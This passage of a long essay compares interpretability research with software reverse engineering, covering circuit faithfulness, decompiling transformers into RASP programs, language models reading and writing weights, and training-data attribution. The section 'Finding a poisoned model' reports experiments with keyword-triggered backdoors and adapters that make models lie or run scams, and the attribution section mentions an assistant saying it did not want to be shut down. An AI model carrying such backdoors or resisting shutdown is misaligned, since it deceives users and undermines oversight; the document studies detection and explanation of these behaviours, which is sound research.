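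Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested how often this misleads researchers. They took reference circuits for 14 tasks, swapped some of the connections or heads for others, and compared the resulting circuits in pairs of equal size. They scored each circuit on faithfulness, here meaning how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's, and on how often it gave the model's own answer on 100 new prompts. For the year task in the table, they instead counted an answer as correct if the second year was later than the first. The table shows how often the circuit that did worse on new prompts had the better faithfulness score, for four tasks in ordinary language models.

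| Task | Resampling | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Complete a later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Complete Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Complete an acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On the year task with zero as the substitute, the circuit with the better faithfulness score was the more accurate of the two less than half the time. When it was the less accurate one, its accuracy was lower by about 26 percentage points on average.

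The comparison somewhat favours resampling, because the test on new prompts used resampling too. Some disagreement is also inevitable, since a circuit can match the model's top answer while getting the other probabilities wrong. But even with resampling, the worse circuit had the better score in 13 to 24% of pairs among circuits found by ACDC and three other methods, so the problem isn't limited to circuits that the team altered on purpose.

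Geng and colleagues think part of the reason is that the substitutes change the inputs to the parts that remain, so those parts no longer compute what they did in the full model. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of the 100 persistent errors they selected. A circuit can therefore score well partly because it happens to work with the substitutes.

On new prompts, the reference circuits in InterpBench agreed with the full network on 97 to 100% of answers, and the indirect-object circuit agreed with GPT-2 on 99%. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' figure of 87%, because a model can lose part of its preference for a name and still choose it. However, the new prompts were for the same tasks, and Huang and colleagues note that circuits are usually tied to particular templates and input lengths. A circuit is therefore more like a dynamic slice for a family of similar runs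 than a description of everything the model does with names.

### A guarantee, or a measurement

Weiser's slices are guaranteed to give the same values as the original program whenever the original finishes, including on inputs nobody has tried. A slicing tool may keep lines that don't matter, but it never deletes one that does. A circuit, by contrast, may leave out something that matters on untested inputs, and it may also include parts that happen to work well with the substitutes.

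Even a perfect match on every input wouldn't settle which parts are responsible. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define a circuit as the minimal part of a network responsible for a task, but several parts may qualify. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs and six components:

| Component | Its output |
|---|---|
| v1 | x2 |
| v2 and v3 | x1 |
| v4 and v5 | x1 XOR x2 |
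| v6 | 0 |

The network outputs 1 when an odd number of components output 1. The matching pairs cancel, so the result is always x2. A circuit containing only v1 reproduces this exactly, and so does a circuit containing only v2 and v4, though the two circuits share no components.

The example also shows how deletion can stop too early. Deleting any one of v1, v2 or v3 changes the result, so a method that tests components one at a time would keep all three, even though v2 and v3 can be deleted together. Binkley and colleagues handle a similar problem in code by trying to delete up to three neighbouring lines at once, because an opening bracket and its closing bracket must be deleted together. In a network, however, the components that cancel each other out could be anywhere.

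Hadad and colleagues have nevertheless obtained guarantees for some circuits. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input. A verification program then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount, for any image within a small distance of the chosen ones. If it can't, they put the component under test back into the circuit.

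They compared the verified circuits with circuits tested only on sampled images, using networks that classify digits, small pictures and traffic signs, and one trained on aircraft taxiing data. Depending on the dataset, between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits tested by sampling stayed accurate throughout the region, compared with 100% of the verified ones. The verified circuits were only slightly larger, averaging about 16 neurons instead of 13 for digits. But each took between 3 and 50 minutes to find, while sampling took less than a second. Verification programs can't yet handle the largest models, and the guarantee covers only inputs close to the chosen images, while Weiser's covers every input.

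## Can trained weights be decompiled into a readable program?

A circuit shows which parts of a network matter for a task, but researchers still have to work out what those parts compute, and their answer usually holds only for inputs of one form. A decompiler turns a binary into a program in something like C, which programmers can read and run on inputs of any length. If researchers could translate weights the same way, they would have the readable source code in Olah's analogy.

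### From bytes to a loop

Decompilers work in stages. Take a function that receives two values, a and b, and whose first two bytes are 31 C0 in hexadecimal. Disassembly looks up such bytes in the processor's manual. On an ordinary PC, these two set one of the processor's registers (its few working stores) to zero. Simplified, the whole function is:

```
1  r1 = 0
2  r2 = 0
3  if r2 >= b, go to 8
4  r3 = 4 bytes from address a + 4 × r2
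5  r1 = r1 + r3
6  r2 = r2 + 1
7  go to 3
8  return r1
```

The decompiler then draws a control-flow graph, which groups lines that always run together and connects each group to whatever can run next. Here the arrow from line 7 back to line 3 reveals a loop. Data-flow analysis follows the values. Only line 5 uses r3, so the decompiler can merge lines 4 and 5. Type recovery works as it did for the unknown record earlier: the code reads four bytes at a time and adds them as whole numbers, so a must be the address of a list of such numbers. Finally, structuring replaces the jumps with the loops and conditions of an ordinary language:

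```
int f(int *a, int b) {
    int r1 = 0;
    for (int r2 = 0; r2 < b; r2++)
        r1 += a[r2];
    return r1;
}
```

The function adds up a list, and a name-prediction tool might now suggest `total` for r1. The early stages depend mostly on facts about the processor, but structuring usually works because programmers wrote the original code with loops and conditions. When the jumps don't fit these patterns, the decompiler has to leave some of them in its output.

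There is little direct evidence that better output helps analysts. *StackSight* (2024) describes a test in which 15 graduate students and developers answered questions about decompiled WebAssembly, a binary format for web browsers. The rate of correct answers was at least 20% higher with the new tool's output, but only two or three people answered each question. Other studies mainly asked for opinions. The output of *ALT4Decompile* (2025) received the most votes from 12 people, and the least experienced of them seemed to benefit most. For *The Incredible Shrinking Context... in a Decompiler Near You* (2024), eight specialists rated how accurately three tools expressed the logic of blockchain programs. Such opinions may not predict performance, since the reverse engineers who tested DIRTY strongly preferred its names but did not answer questions more accurately.

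Better algorithms also can't fix every fault in a decompiler's output. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026), a survey, describes how Luke Dramko and colleagues compared original C code with the output of four decompilers. Better rules or types might correct some of the faults they found, but others required information from outside the binary, such as the original names.

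A reverse engineer replying to Nanda's notes pointed out that professionals have relied on automatic tools for decades, which is probably more convincing evidence than these small studies. The engineer, who works on automating such analysis, argues that interpretability has more to learn from those tools than from manual habits. In the engineer's view, a network drawn as a graph of components is already at roughly the middle stage of decompilation. The later stages look for familiar patterns in the graph and replace each with one larger node. For example, a tangle of optimised instructions may become a single call to strcpy, the standard C function for copying text. Induction heads might be the first such pattern for networks.

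### A language for what transformers compute

A decompiler also needs a language to translate into. C suits processors, but its loops and jumps are a poor match for a transformer, which runs the same steps on every input. In 2021 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav proposed RASP, a language whose operations mirror a transformer's. In RASP, `select` chooses which positions each position attends to and `aggregate` averages the values there, which together correspond to an attention head. Elementwise operations compute a value at each position separately, as a layer of neurons does.

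Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, compiles RASP programs into transformer weights, so researchers know what the network computes and can check whether an interpretability method finds it. It gives each variable its own non-overlapping directions in the residual stream. Several teams have recovered RASP programs from Tracr's networks, but this is like testing a decompiler only on very tidy code from one compiler.

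Some researchers start with networks suited to translation into code. *Weights to Code* (2026) trains a special transformer whose operations gradually become discrete, then extracts a program from it. An older system called MIPS analyzes a small network as it solves problems and generates Python code that does the same, according to IAIFI, an AI and physics institute whose researchers helped build it.

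### An exact translation, with one condition

Huang and colleagues decompile small transformers that have GPT-2's architecture and that they trained by standard methods. They first translate the whole network into a program without trying to make it readable, then delete nearly all of the program.

The target is a dialect called D-RASP. Its programs start from two variables: `token`, which records the symbol at each position, and `pos`, which records the position's number. At the input, the residual stream is the sum of one contribution from each. An attention head decides how much one position attends to another by multiplying their vectors together, with learned weights in between. Since each vector is a sum of two contributions, the product expands as in school algebra:

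(t + p)(t' + p') = tt' + tp' + pt' + pp'

Each term has a plain meaning and becomes a `select` line. The first term is how strongly one symbol attends to another regardless of their positions, and the last is how strongly one position attends to another regardless of the symbols there. The head's output likewise splits into an average of the symbols it attended to and an average of their positions. These averages are new variables, which the next layer expands in turn.

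This avoids much of the trouble with variables in the residual stream, because the attention lines refer to symbols and positions instead of the numbers in the stream. The program's length also doesn't depend on how many numbers the stream has. Neurons are harder to translate, and the first translation copies each layer of them as an unexplained function.

The condition concerns layer normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream to a standard size. As in the self-repair example, this makes one component's contribution depend on the size of the others, so the sum no longer splits into independent terms. Huang and colleagues prove that if replacing the rescaling with fixed multipliers changes nothing, the D-RASP program gives exactly the same outputs as the network. In practice, they train the multipliers and check how much changes. Luca Baroni and colleagues showed in 2025 that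 further training can make language models as large as GPT-2 XL work without the rescaling, with little loss in performance, so the condition is less restrictive than it sounds.

### From 16 million lines to three

One of the test networks had four layers with four heads each and had learned to find the most frequent character in a string. Its exact program is far too long to read. At each layer, each of the four heads adds a new version of every existing variable, which multiplies the number of variables by five. The neurons then double that number, because the team splits the neurons' function into one part for each variable. Each head also needs a `select` line for every pair of variables that it could compare.

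| Layer | Variables before | `select` lines for pairs | Variables after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,600 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 160,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,000,000 | 20,000 |

With the remaining lines, the program comes to 16,201,616 lines. A one-layer network for the same task needs only 56.

The team prunes the long version in stages without ever writing it out, using trainable gates like those described in the last section. The first gates each control a whole group of lines. A program passes if, on at least 90% of test inputs, every prediction in its answer matches the network's. The team tries several pruning strengths and keeps the shortest program that passes.

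The remaining program still contains learned matrices and functions. The team tries to replace these with library operations, such as "attend to the same symbol" or "attend to the previous position", and keeps a replacement only if the program still passes. If no library operation fits, the team tries to reduce a matrix to a few whole numbers or inspects a function's inputs and outputs by hand.

Both networks for the most frequent character shrink to the same three lines, which in simplified notation are:

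```
1  shares = aggregate(all positions equally, token)
2  scores = project(shares, each character to itself)
3  prediction = softmax(scores)
```

For the string `abaca`, ignoring the markers at its start and end, line 1 gives a share of 0.6 for `a` and 0.2 each for `b` and `c`. Line 2 uses each character's share as its score, and line 3 turns the scores into probabilities, so `a` gets the highest. No `select` lines remain, because a head that attends to everything equally makes no comparisons. Nothing about position remains either, since order doesn't affect frequency. A reader can see from the program, but not from a list of heads, that this works for a string of any length.

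The other programs are nearly as short. For copying a string without repeated symbols, the method produced the two steps of an induction head, although it wasn't programmed to look for them. For sorting, each number attends most strongly to the smallest number larger than itself, and the neurons then turn the average into a single choice.

The program for brackets nested up to four deep averages over the text so far to get the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker that starts every text. The marker occurs exactly once, so dividing the difference between the two bracket shares by the marker's share gives the depth. After three opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, and the depth is (3/5 − 1/5) / (1/5) = 2. The program allows another opening bracket while the depth is below four, and allows the text to end when the depth is zero.

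### When decompilation fails

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For the eight tasks on which at least one network handled the longer inputs, they also trained ten networks that differed only in random seed. They counted a network as generalising if it got more than 90% of the longest inputs right.

| Task | Best accuracy on 101–150 tokens | Generalised, of 10 | Decompiled, of 10 |
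|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 99.7% | 10 | 10 |
| More frequent of two bits | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| The same for three interleaved strings | 97.9% | 0 | 2 |
| Sort numbers | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| Count from one number to another | 99.3% | 1 | 1 |
| Copy, no repeated symbols | 99.1% | 7 | 7 |
| Copy backwards, no repeated symbols | 99.6% | 8 | 9 |
| Copy, no repeated pairs | 99.8% | 10 | 7 |
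| Copy, repeats allowed | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| Odd or even number of ones | 63.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Binary addition | 0% | not tested | not tested |

The method could turn the best network for each of the first eight tasks into a program, but it could not do this for any network trained on the last three. The team also used 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. Networks generalised on 14 of them, and the method worked for nine of those 14 and none of the other three. It worked for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep but not up to 3, so a failure may depend more on the particular network than on the task.

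Earlier researchers had conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks with a short RASP program. This makes sense because an instruction such as "average over all positions" doesn't depend on input length. A network that relies on shortcuts that work only on short inputs contains no such instruction for a decompiler to recover.

But the test may account for some of the link. If a network failed on long inputs, its program had to reproduce those mistakes to pass. So the team took six networks that were almost perfect up to 50 tokens and poor beyond 100, and required a match only up to 50. Three of them then passed the layer normalisation step that had stopped them before, while the other three still failed it completely. A network can therefore perform a simple task almost perfectly even when this method cannot find a short program for it.

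The 90% criterion is also lenient by software standards. A decompiled program that behaved differently from the binary on one input in ten would be useless for many purposes, and in safety work the behaviour that matters may occur on exactly those inputs.

### Language models that write weights

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2 November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could read and write the weights of small networks without a special compiler. Given the rules and source code of Breakout, the model wrote in one reply a network that averaged 517 points. A network of the same shape, trained for 500 million steps with a standard reinforcement learning method, scored 25, though that baseline was probably weak.

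When Goworek and colleagues repeated the experiment three times, Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307. To rule out memorization, they also asked for networks to play mirrored and upside-down versions of Breakout that exist nowhere else. These networks averaged 515, while the network for the normal game scored almost nothing on either version.

Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated Astra's Breakout network into Python, and both translations matched the network's moves in all 49,189 states tested. Both models had the game's source code and could analyse the weights with Python, but were instructed not to run the network. They both found the design that Astra had described when it wrote the weights. In the first layer, two units record the ball's direction and four compute where it will come down, allowing for bounces. The second layer steers the paddle to that spot. Nothing in the network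 responds to the bricks. When given no information about the game, both models still produced programs that matched the network and worked out that its inputs formed a 10 by 10 grid.

Large weights made the translation easier. Astra used weights of up to 1,000, which push a unit fully on or fully off, so Python can express the unit as an `if` statement. A network written by Opus 5.5 used much smaller weights in its decision units, and its translation was exact only for board positions that can actually occur. The method also worked on a network that scored only one point, and the translation reproduced its mistakes.

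Maier (2026) argues in *Weight-Space Programming* that Astra designed a program and then compiled it, so its success is not evidence that it understands weights produced by training. Goworek and colleagues' comparison with older models supports this. In July 2026, the best Breakout program by Opus 5, then the current version of Claude, scored 580 points, but Opus 5's networks scored only about 31. The newer models had apparently learned to translate a strategy they could already write as code into weights. Decompiling their networks is therefore similar to decompiling Tracr's.

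Recognising handwritten digits is a fairer test of whether Astra can write a network without a program to compile. Astra's networks got 49.6% right on average, compared with 82% for matching each image to the closest average image of a digit and 96.7% for ordinary training. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a similar task, with feedback after each attempt, and found that it relied on hand-crafted techniques from before deep learning.

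### Reading networks that nobody wrote

Astra and Opus 5.5 also did well at naming the game that a trained network played. In Goworek and colleagues' replication, they named the right game for all 12 networks they were given, but did no better than chance when the team shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix. They were therefore using the weights and not just guessing from the network's shape.

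But much of the answer was visible in the first layer. Each input stood for one grid cell and one labelled kind of object, such as the player's piece or an obstacle. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, showed that three lines of Python turn that layer's weights into a heatmap where a person can see Breakout's paddle along the bottom row or Pac-Man's maze. The pictures emerge because training leaves a cell's weights small if nothing ever appears in that cell.

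Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games they chose. One was Whac-A-Mole. Moles pop up from nine holes, and the player hits one by choosing to do nothing. Astra found the holes and named the game in all three attempts. An earlier network had used only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But it incorrectly reported that the player catches a mole by stepping on it and should avoid the action that actually hits moles.

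In another of the games, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the layout well but called the game Frogger and never noticed where the bullets came from. Astra seldom reasoned as a reverse engineer would, but it did in one of three attempts at a shooting game in which "up" and "down" fire shots. The player's piece never left the middle row, yet those two actions had strong weights, so Astra inferred that they must do something other than move.

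Experiments on image classifiers show more clearly how a language model uses familiar examples to fill gaps in its reading of the weights. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Opus 5.5 the weights of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Opus named the dataset and correctly grouped the vehicle outputs. When Ahmed rearranged the outputs, Opus still found the group in its new place but misnamed every output in it, because it assumed the usual order. When Ahmed shuffled the weights, Opus still answered CIFAR-10, but its confidence fell from 90% to 45%. The network's shape alone suggests that dataset, so the shuffled control showed that Opus was guessing the dataset.

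In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) found much the same with small language models trained on Python, Japanese in Roman letters, or English. When the input and output layers were removed, Opus 5.5 said the training text was English in all 15 attempts, which was right for only one of the three networks. But it included the real copying head in its answer every time, using a calculation that people had already worked out, and it recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained. Models like Opus 5.5 can recover structure that follows from the arithmetic, but for meaning they often rely on what such networks usually do.

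AI agents are also better at small networks than at language models. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) gave agents 42 tasks and scored each from 0 to 1. GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.93 for reading weights and 0.86 for writing them, but 0.57 for repairing networks, even with four of the hardest repairs excluded. No agent's repair of a language model came close to one found by ordinary training.

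The most widely reported repair, however, was to a language model. Takehi and colleagues had Astra edit 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, which raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, points out that Astra used Python and ran the model on practice problems, so it did more than read the weights. The edit mostly stopped Qwen from repeating itself until it ran out of space, and didn't teach it any maths.

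Kundu's replication with Opus 5.5 reached 58.1% by changing different weights. Astra had removed a direction inside the model linked to the loops, while Opus changed only the output stage, partly by making word choice more random. Both repairs worked, so a successful edit doesn't show that the editor found the original cause, let alone decompiled the model.

### Finding a poisoned model

A decompiler for language models would be especially useful for finding hidden behaviour. Goworek and colleagues trained small models to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. They gave Astra the weights of one poisoned and one clean model as text and asked it which was poisoned, without letting it use Python.

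Astra was right in all ten attempts when the poison was part of the main training. It based its answers on rarely used tokens that looked trained in one model and untouched in the other. It took these tokens for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish, which the team had drawn from the whole vocabulary. When the team instead added the poison in a short final round of training, Astra was right seven times out of ten, which could easily be luck.

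The team also tested adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. In 23 of 32 cases, Astra could tell an adapter that made a model lie or run a scam from one that only changed its style. It did no better than chance when the bad behaviour appeared only in response to a keyword, and it never found the keyword or described what the model would do in these tests. In an ordinary binary, such a keyword would often appear among the text strings, which reverse engineers check first.

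Identifying the suspicious model could still help an auditor decide where to look, but it reveals little about what was changed.

### How much of a language model is a program?

Decompilation has so far succeeded on weights that hold a short program, either one that someone put there or one learned in training on a simple task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be a simple RASP program, because its training data is so varied. They think it may contain smaller programs for particular tasks, and induction heads are the best evidence for this. Nobody knows how much of a large model such programs would account for.

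Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) come closest to an estimate in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. They showed a language model examples of where an attention head attends and asked it to write a Python function that predicts the head's attention from the text alone. They scored each function by how much its predictions overlapped with the head's actual attention. For example, if a head gives two words 0.8 and 0.2 of its attention and the function predicts 1 and 0, the overlap is 0.8 / 1.2, or about 67%. The best functions averaged 69% for GPT-2 and 79% for a Llama model with three billion weights.

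The team then replaced the models' real attention patterns with the functions. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. Inserting functions of the wrong type did far more damage, so matching the function to the head matters.

However, the team replaced the best-matched heads first, and many of these attend mainly to the first token and do little else. In TinyLlama, a smaller model, deleting such heads did no more harm than replacing them, up to about a quarter of all heads. In GPT-2 and the larger Llama model, replacing heads with the functions did less harm than deleting them. But in GPT-2 and TinyLlama, nearly every head's best match was a function written for another head, so a good match may describe a common pattern without explaining that head's purpose.

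The functions also predict only where a head attends. The original weights still determine what information the head copies from there, and all the neurons are unchanged. Replacing a quarter of the heads this way therefore turns much less than a quarter of the model into Python.

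## What replaces the author, the documentation and the change history?

Even a perfect decompiler might show only that a program rejects orders above 500 euros, not whether the limit comes from a law, a contract or a leftover test. To find out, maintainers normally ask the author, read the documentation or search the change history. A trained network has no author who could explain its weights, so researchers have to rely on whatever remains from its training.

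### The theory in the programmer's head

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that documents can never fully answer such questions. In his main example, the group that wrote a compiler gave a second group the annotated code and design discussions so that they could extend it to a slightly larger language. In several major cases, the second group proposed patches that would have ruined the design, although the documentation discussed the facilities they should have used. The first group spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

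Naur concluded that a program's authors had something its documents lacked, which he called a theory. He took the term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that having a theory includes being able to use and defend it. A programmer with the theory of a program can relate each part to the outside world, justify why it is the way it is, and see how a new demand resembles something the program already does. Miller illustrates Ryle's point in *Defending the Incommunicability of Programs* with the example that someone could know every fact about juggling and still be unable to juggle.

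In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if people keep using it. He thought re-establishing the theory from documentation alone was "strictly impossible", and advised new teams to write the program again in most cases.

The main objection is that programmers often revive dead programs. Goedecke, in *In defense of not understanding your codebase*, describes taking over abandoned systems by working out one process from end to end and then branching out. He also thinks large systems contain too many quirks for anyone to rebuild them from scratch. Donald Knuth, whom Miller quotes, believed that better documentation could communicate everything maintainers need. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) claims the opposite of Naur's view, arguing that a program's theory has to be stored outside AI coding agents, mainly in the code, because they retain nothing between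 sessions.

CodeUtopia's *In defense of understanding the theory of the program* (2026) argues, in reply to Goedecke, that a newcomer who works out a system has built a new theory, not recovered the original. That is a fair reading of Naur, but it makes his claim much less alarming, because a new theory is often good enough. Naur accepted that a new theory could be built, though he expected this to be costly and the result to conflict with the code in places.

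Nobody ever had a theory of the network, so researchers have no original theory to recover, but Naur's worry about a poor fit still applies. Wyssusek argues in *A Philosophical Re-Appraisal of Peter Naur's Notion of "Programming as Theory Building"* (2007) that different teams are unlikely to arrive at the same theory of a program because they bring different background knowledge to it. Interpretability teams also differ in background knowledge, and they have no author to ask when they disagree.

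### The questions developers find hardest

LaToza and Myers, in *Hard-to-Answer Questions about Code*, asked 179 developers at Microsoft which hard questions about code they had recently asked. They sorted the answers into 94 distinct questions. The largest category was rationale, with 42 reports:

| Question | Reports |
|---|---|
| Why wasn't it done this other way? | 15 |
| Why was it done this way? | 14 |
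| Was this intentional, accidental, or a hack? | 9 |
| How did this ever work? | 4 |

Another 23 reports were about the code's history. The counts show which questions developers remembered as hard, which may not be the ones they asked most often.

*Maintaining Mental Models* (LaToza, Venolia and DeLine, 2006), an earlier survey at Microsoft, similarly found that 66% of developers considered understanding the rationale behind code a serious problem, more than for any other problem listed. Developers usually looked for answers in the code first. They spent 42% of their time understanding code on reading it, 20% on using a debugger, and 16% on reading the notes and differences recorded with earlier changes. If that failed, they asked a colleague. Almost every team had a "historian", often its lead developer, who answered these questions. But developers very rarely wrote the answers down, so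 the next person had to ask again.

This system fails when the colleague is away. Ko, DeLine and Venolia observed 17 developers at work for *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams*. They found that developers' questions about why code was written a particular way were among the ones they most often had to postpone, often because only an absent colleague knew the answer.

Version history can help because it records who changed which lines and when, usually with a short message. Al Safwan's *Unfolding the Rationale for Code Commits* reports that learning why code was changed is one of the main motives for reading this history, though the reasons can be hard to find there. A message such as "fix rounding" describes the change without explaining why the old rounding was wrong.

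### What would the author have done?

A reverse engineer often has no colleagues to ask and no change history to read, so she tries to imagine the author. Itay Yona told Nanda that there are many ways to implement a behaviour, and that he asks himself which one the programmer might have chosen.

A single guess about a programmer's reasons can explain several parts of a program. Suppose an old billing program mishandles invoices dated after 1999. A programmer with little computer memory to spare would probably have stored only the last two digits of each year, so the reverse engineer looks for code that subtracts one two-digit number from another. If she finds it, she can expect the same shortcut in the code that calculates customers' ages.

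Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, works without such reasons. For each batch of examples, it calculates how the error would change if each weight increased slightly, and adjusts all the weights at once:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit of weight)

Researchers have to study training to learn which solutions it tends to find. They can't work this out by imagining what they would have chosen, because the training procedure never compares two designs or decides to save memory.

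### Watching a mechanism form

A checkpoint is a copy of a network's weights saved during training, so a series of checkpoints is the closest thing a network has to a version history. Comparing checkpoints showed, for example, that induction heads form within a short period early in training.

They can also show changes that don't appear in the network's behaviour. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which is like telling the time on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of all pairs of numbers. The network soon answered those pairs perfectly but failed on the rest. Much later, it fairly suddenly learned to answer the rest too.

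The team studied the finished network and found that it represented numbers as rotations around a circle, at a few frequencies, and added the rotations. They then removed those frequencies from each checkpoint.

1. Until about the 1,400th pass through the training data, removing the frequencies made little difference, because the network had memorised the answers.
2. Until about the 9,400th pass, removing them did more and more damage. The network was coming to rely on the rotations, although it still failed on new pairs.
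3. By about the 14,000th pass, the memorised answers had faded and the network handled new pairs correctly.

Someone who watched only the network's answers would have dated the mechanism to the third stage, but it had been growing since the second. The history also suggested that a cause was the weight decay used in training, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so works against keeping two solutions when one is enough.

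A programmer can read old versions of code directly, but the researchers using this method had to understand the finished mechanism before they knew what to look for in the earlier checkpoints.

Checkpoints also help to distinguish a mechanism from the components that implement it. In 2024 Curt Tigges, Michael Hanna and colleagues followed circuits through the training of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. The attention heads that performed a given job sometimes changed while the overall algorithm stayed the same. Version control keeps a similar record when a programmer rewrites a function without changing what it does, but the programmer usually notes this in the commit message.

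### Which training examples were responsible?

The nearest thing to a message between two checkpoints is the data the network trained on in between. Training-data attribution tries to find out which examples contributed most to a particular output. Influence functions, an old statistical method that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to neural networks in 2017, estimate how an output would change if one training example counted slightly more:

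influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here f is the quantity of interest, such as the model's score for a particular answer, and L(z) is the error on the training example z. The symbol ∇ gives the slope with respect to each weight. H, the Hessian, describes how the slopes of the average training error change as the weights change. Dividing by H, in effect, accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains each weight.

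Suppose a model has a single weight, fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. If the error on each number is half the squared distance between it and the weight, the best weight is the average, 4. For the example 10, the slope of the error is 4 − 10 = −6, and H is 1. If f is the weight itself, the influence is 6. Removing this example lowers its share of the average error from a quarter to zero, so the formula predicts that the weight will change by −6/4, from 4 to 2.5. The average of the other three numbers is actually 2. The formula predicts the right direction but underestimates the change, because it is exact only for tiny changes in an example's share.

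The obstacle in a large model is the size of H, which has as many rows and columns as the model has weights. For 52 billion weights, H would contain about 2.7 × 10^21 numbers. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic made the calculation feasible for a model of that size. They treated layers as independent and approximated each layer's part of H with two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the slopes at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion numbers with two million. They also had to narrow down the training text, for instance to passages that shared words with the query.

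A cheaper method, TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020, avoids H by using checkpoints:

influence ≈ sum over checkpoints of step size × (∇L(z) · ∇L(test example))

If the two lists of slopes point the same way at a checkpoint, a training step on z would also have reduced the error on the test example.

In one of Grosse and colleagues' tests, an AI assistant said it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training passages shared phrases with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, they included material about survival and about AIs with humanlike feelings. These passages seem to partly explain why the model wrote what it did, but influence was usually spread over many passages, so a researcher can seldom trace a reply to a single document.

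Juhan Bae and colleagues found in 2022 that the estimates often poorly match what people usually want to know, which is how the network would change if it were retrained without the example. They better match the effect of adjusting the finished network slightly while keeping it close to its current state.

Sometimes a simpler search is enough. When Claude answered English questions in Russian, researchers used descriptions of its activations to find the badly translated training examples that caused the problem.

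### Reading the difference between two models

Programmers often read a diff, a list of the lines that differ between two versions, instead of the whole system. In Anthropic's example, a reviewer checking an update to a million-line program reads only the 50 lines that changed. Researchers similarly compare a base model with a finetuned version, which is the base model after further training on a smaller set of data.

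The XOR counting network shows why listing the changed weights isn't enough. Its output is h1 − 2 × h2. Changing the −2 to −1 by hand makes it compute OR, which is 1 when at least one input is 1. The table compares this edit with a single training step towards OR on the case where both inputs are 1, with squared error and a step size of 0.02.

| | Original | Edited by hand | After one training step |
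|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights into h1 | 1 | 1 | 1.04 |
| Constant in h1 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Both weights into h2 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Constant in h2 | −1 | −1 | −1.08 |
| Weight from h1 to output | 1 | 1 | 1.08 |
| Weight from h2 to output | −2 | −1 | −1.96 |
| Constant in output | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Output when both inputs are 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.84 |

The hand edit gives a one-line diff that a reader can understand. The training step has nearly the same effect in this case but changes all nine numbers, each by at most 0.08.

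Finetuning leaves every neuron in its place, so if neurons are good units, researchers can compare the original and finetuned models neuron by neuron without training a dictionary first. They need to compare what each neuron contributes as well as when it responds. In the hand-edited network, for example, both neurons have the same activations as before on every input, and only the use of h2 has changed.

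Other methods compare learned features. In 2024, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models. Each feature in the dictionary has a direction in each model, and if one of the directions shrinks to almost nothing, the feature seems to exist only in the other model. In 2025, however, Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and others showed that the training penalty can shrink a direction even when the model represents the feature. Unlike a software diff, a crosscoder that compares a model before and after finetuning can therefore list additions that finetuning never made.

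A much simpler comparison works surprisingly well for narrow finetuning. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the original and finetuned versions of a model on the first few tokens of random text and subtracted one set of activations from the other. If the finetuning data was about baking, the difference might point towards words about baking even though the text was unrelated. When the team added the difference to the model's activations, the model produced text resembling the finetuning data. An AI agent given these results was much better at working out the purpose of the finetuning than one that could only prompt the model.

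The traces largely disappeared when Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary pretraining text into the finetuning data. They suspect the traces come from overfitting, in which case the method may work best on the artificial test models that researchers build. A diff also leaves the base model unexplained, which is a bigger gap than in software, where somebody presumably understood the first version.

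### Running history again

Researchers with enough computing power can retrain a network with one thing changed and see what difference it makes. This gives them a big advantage over people who maintain legacy software, who can't repeat a program's development with one change to how the original programmers worked.

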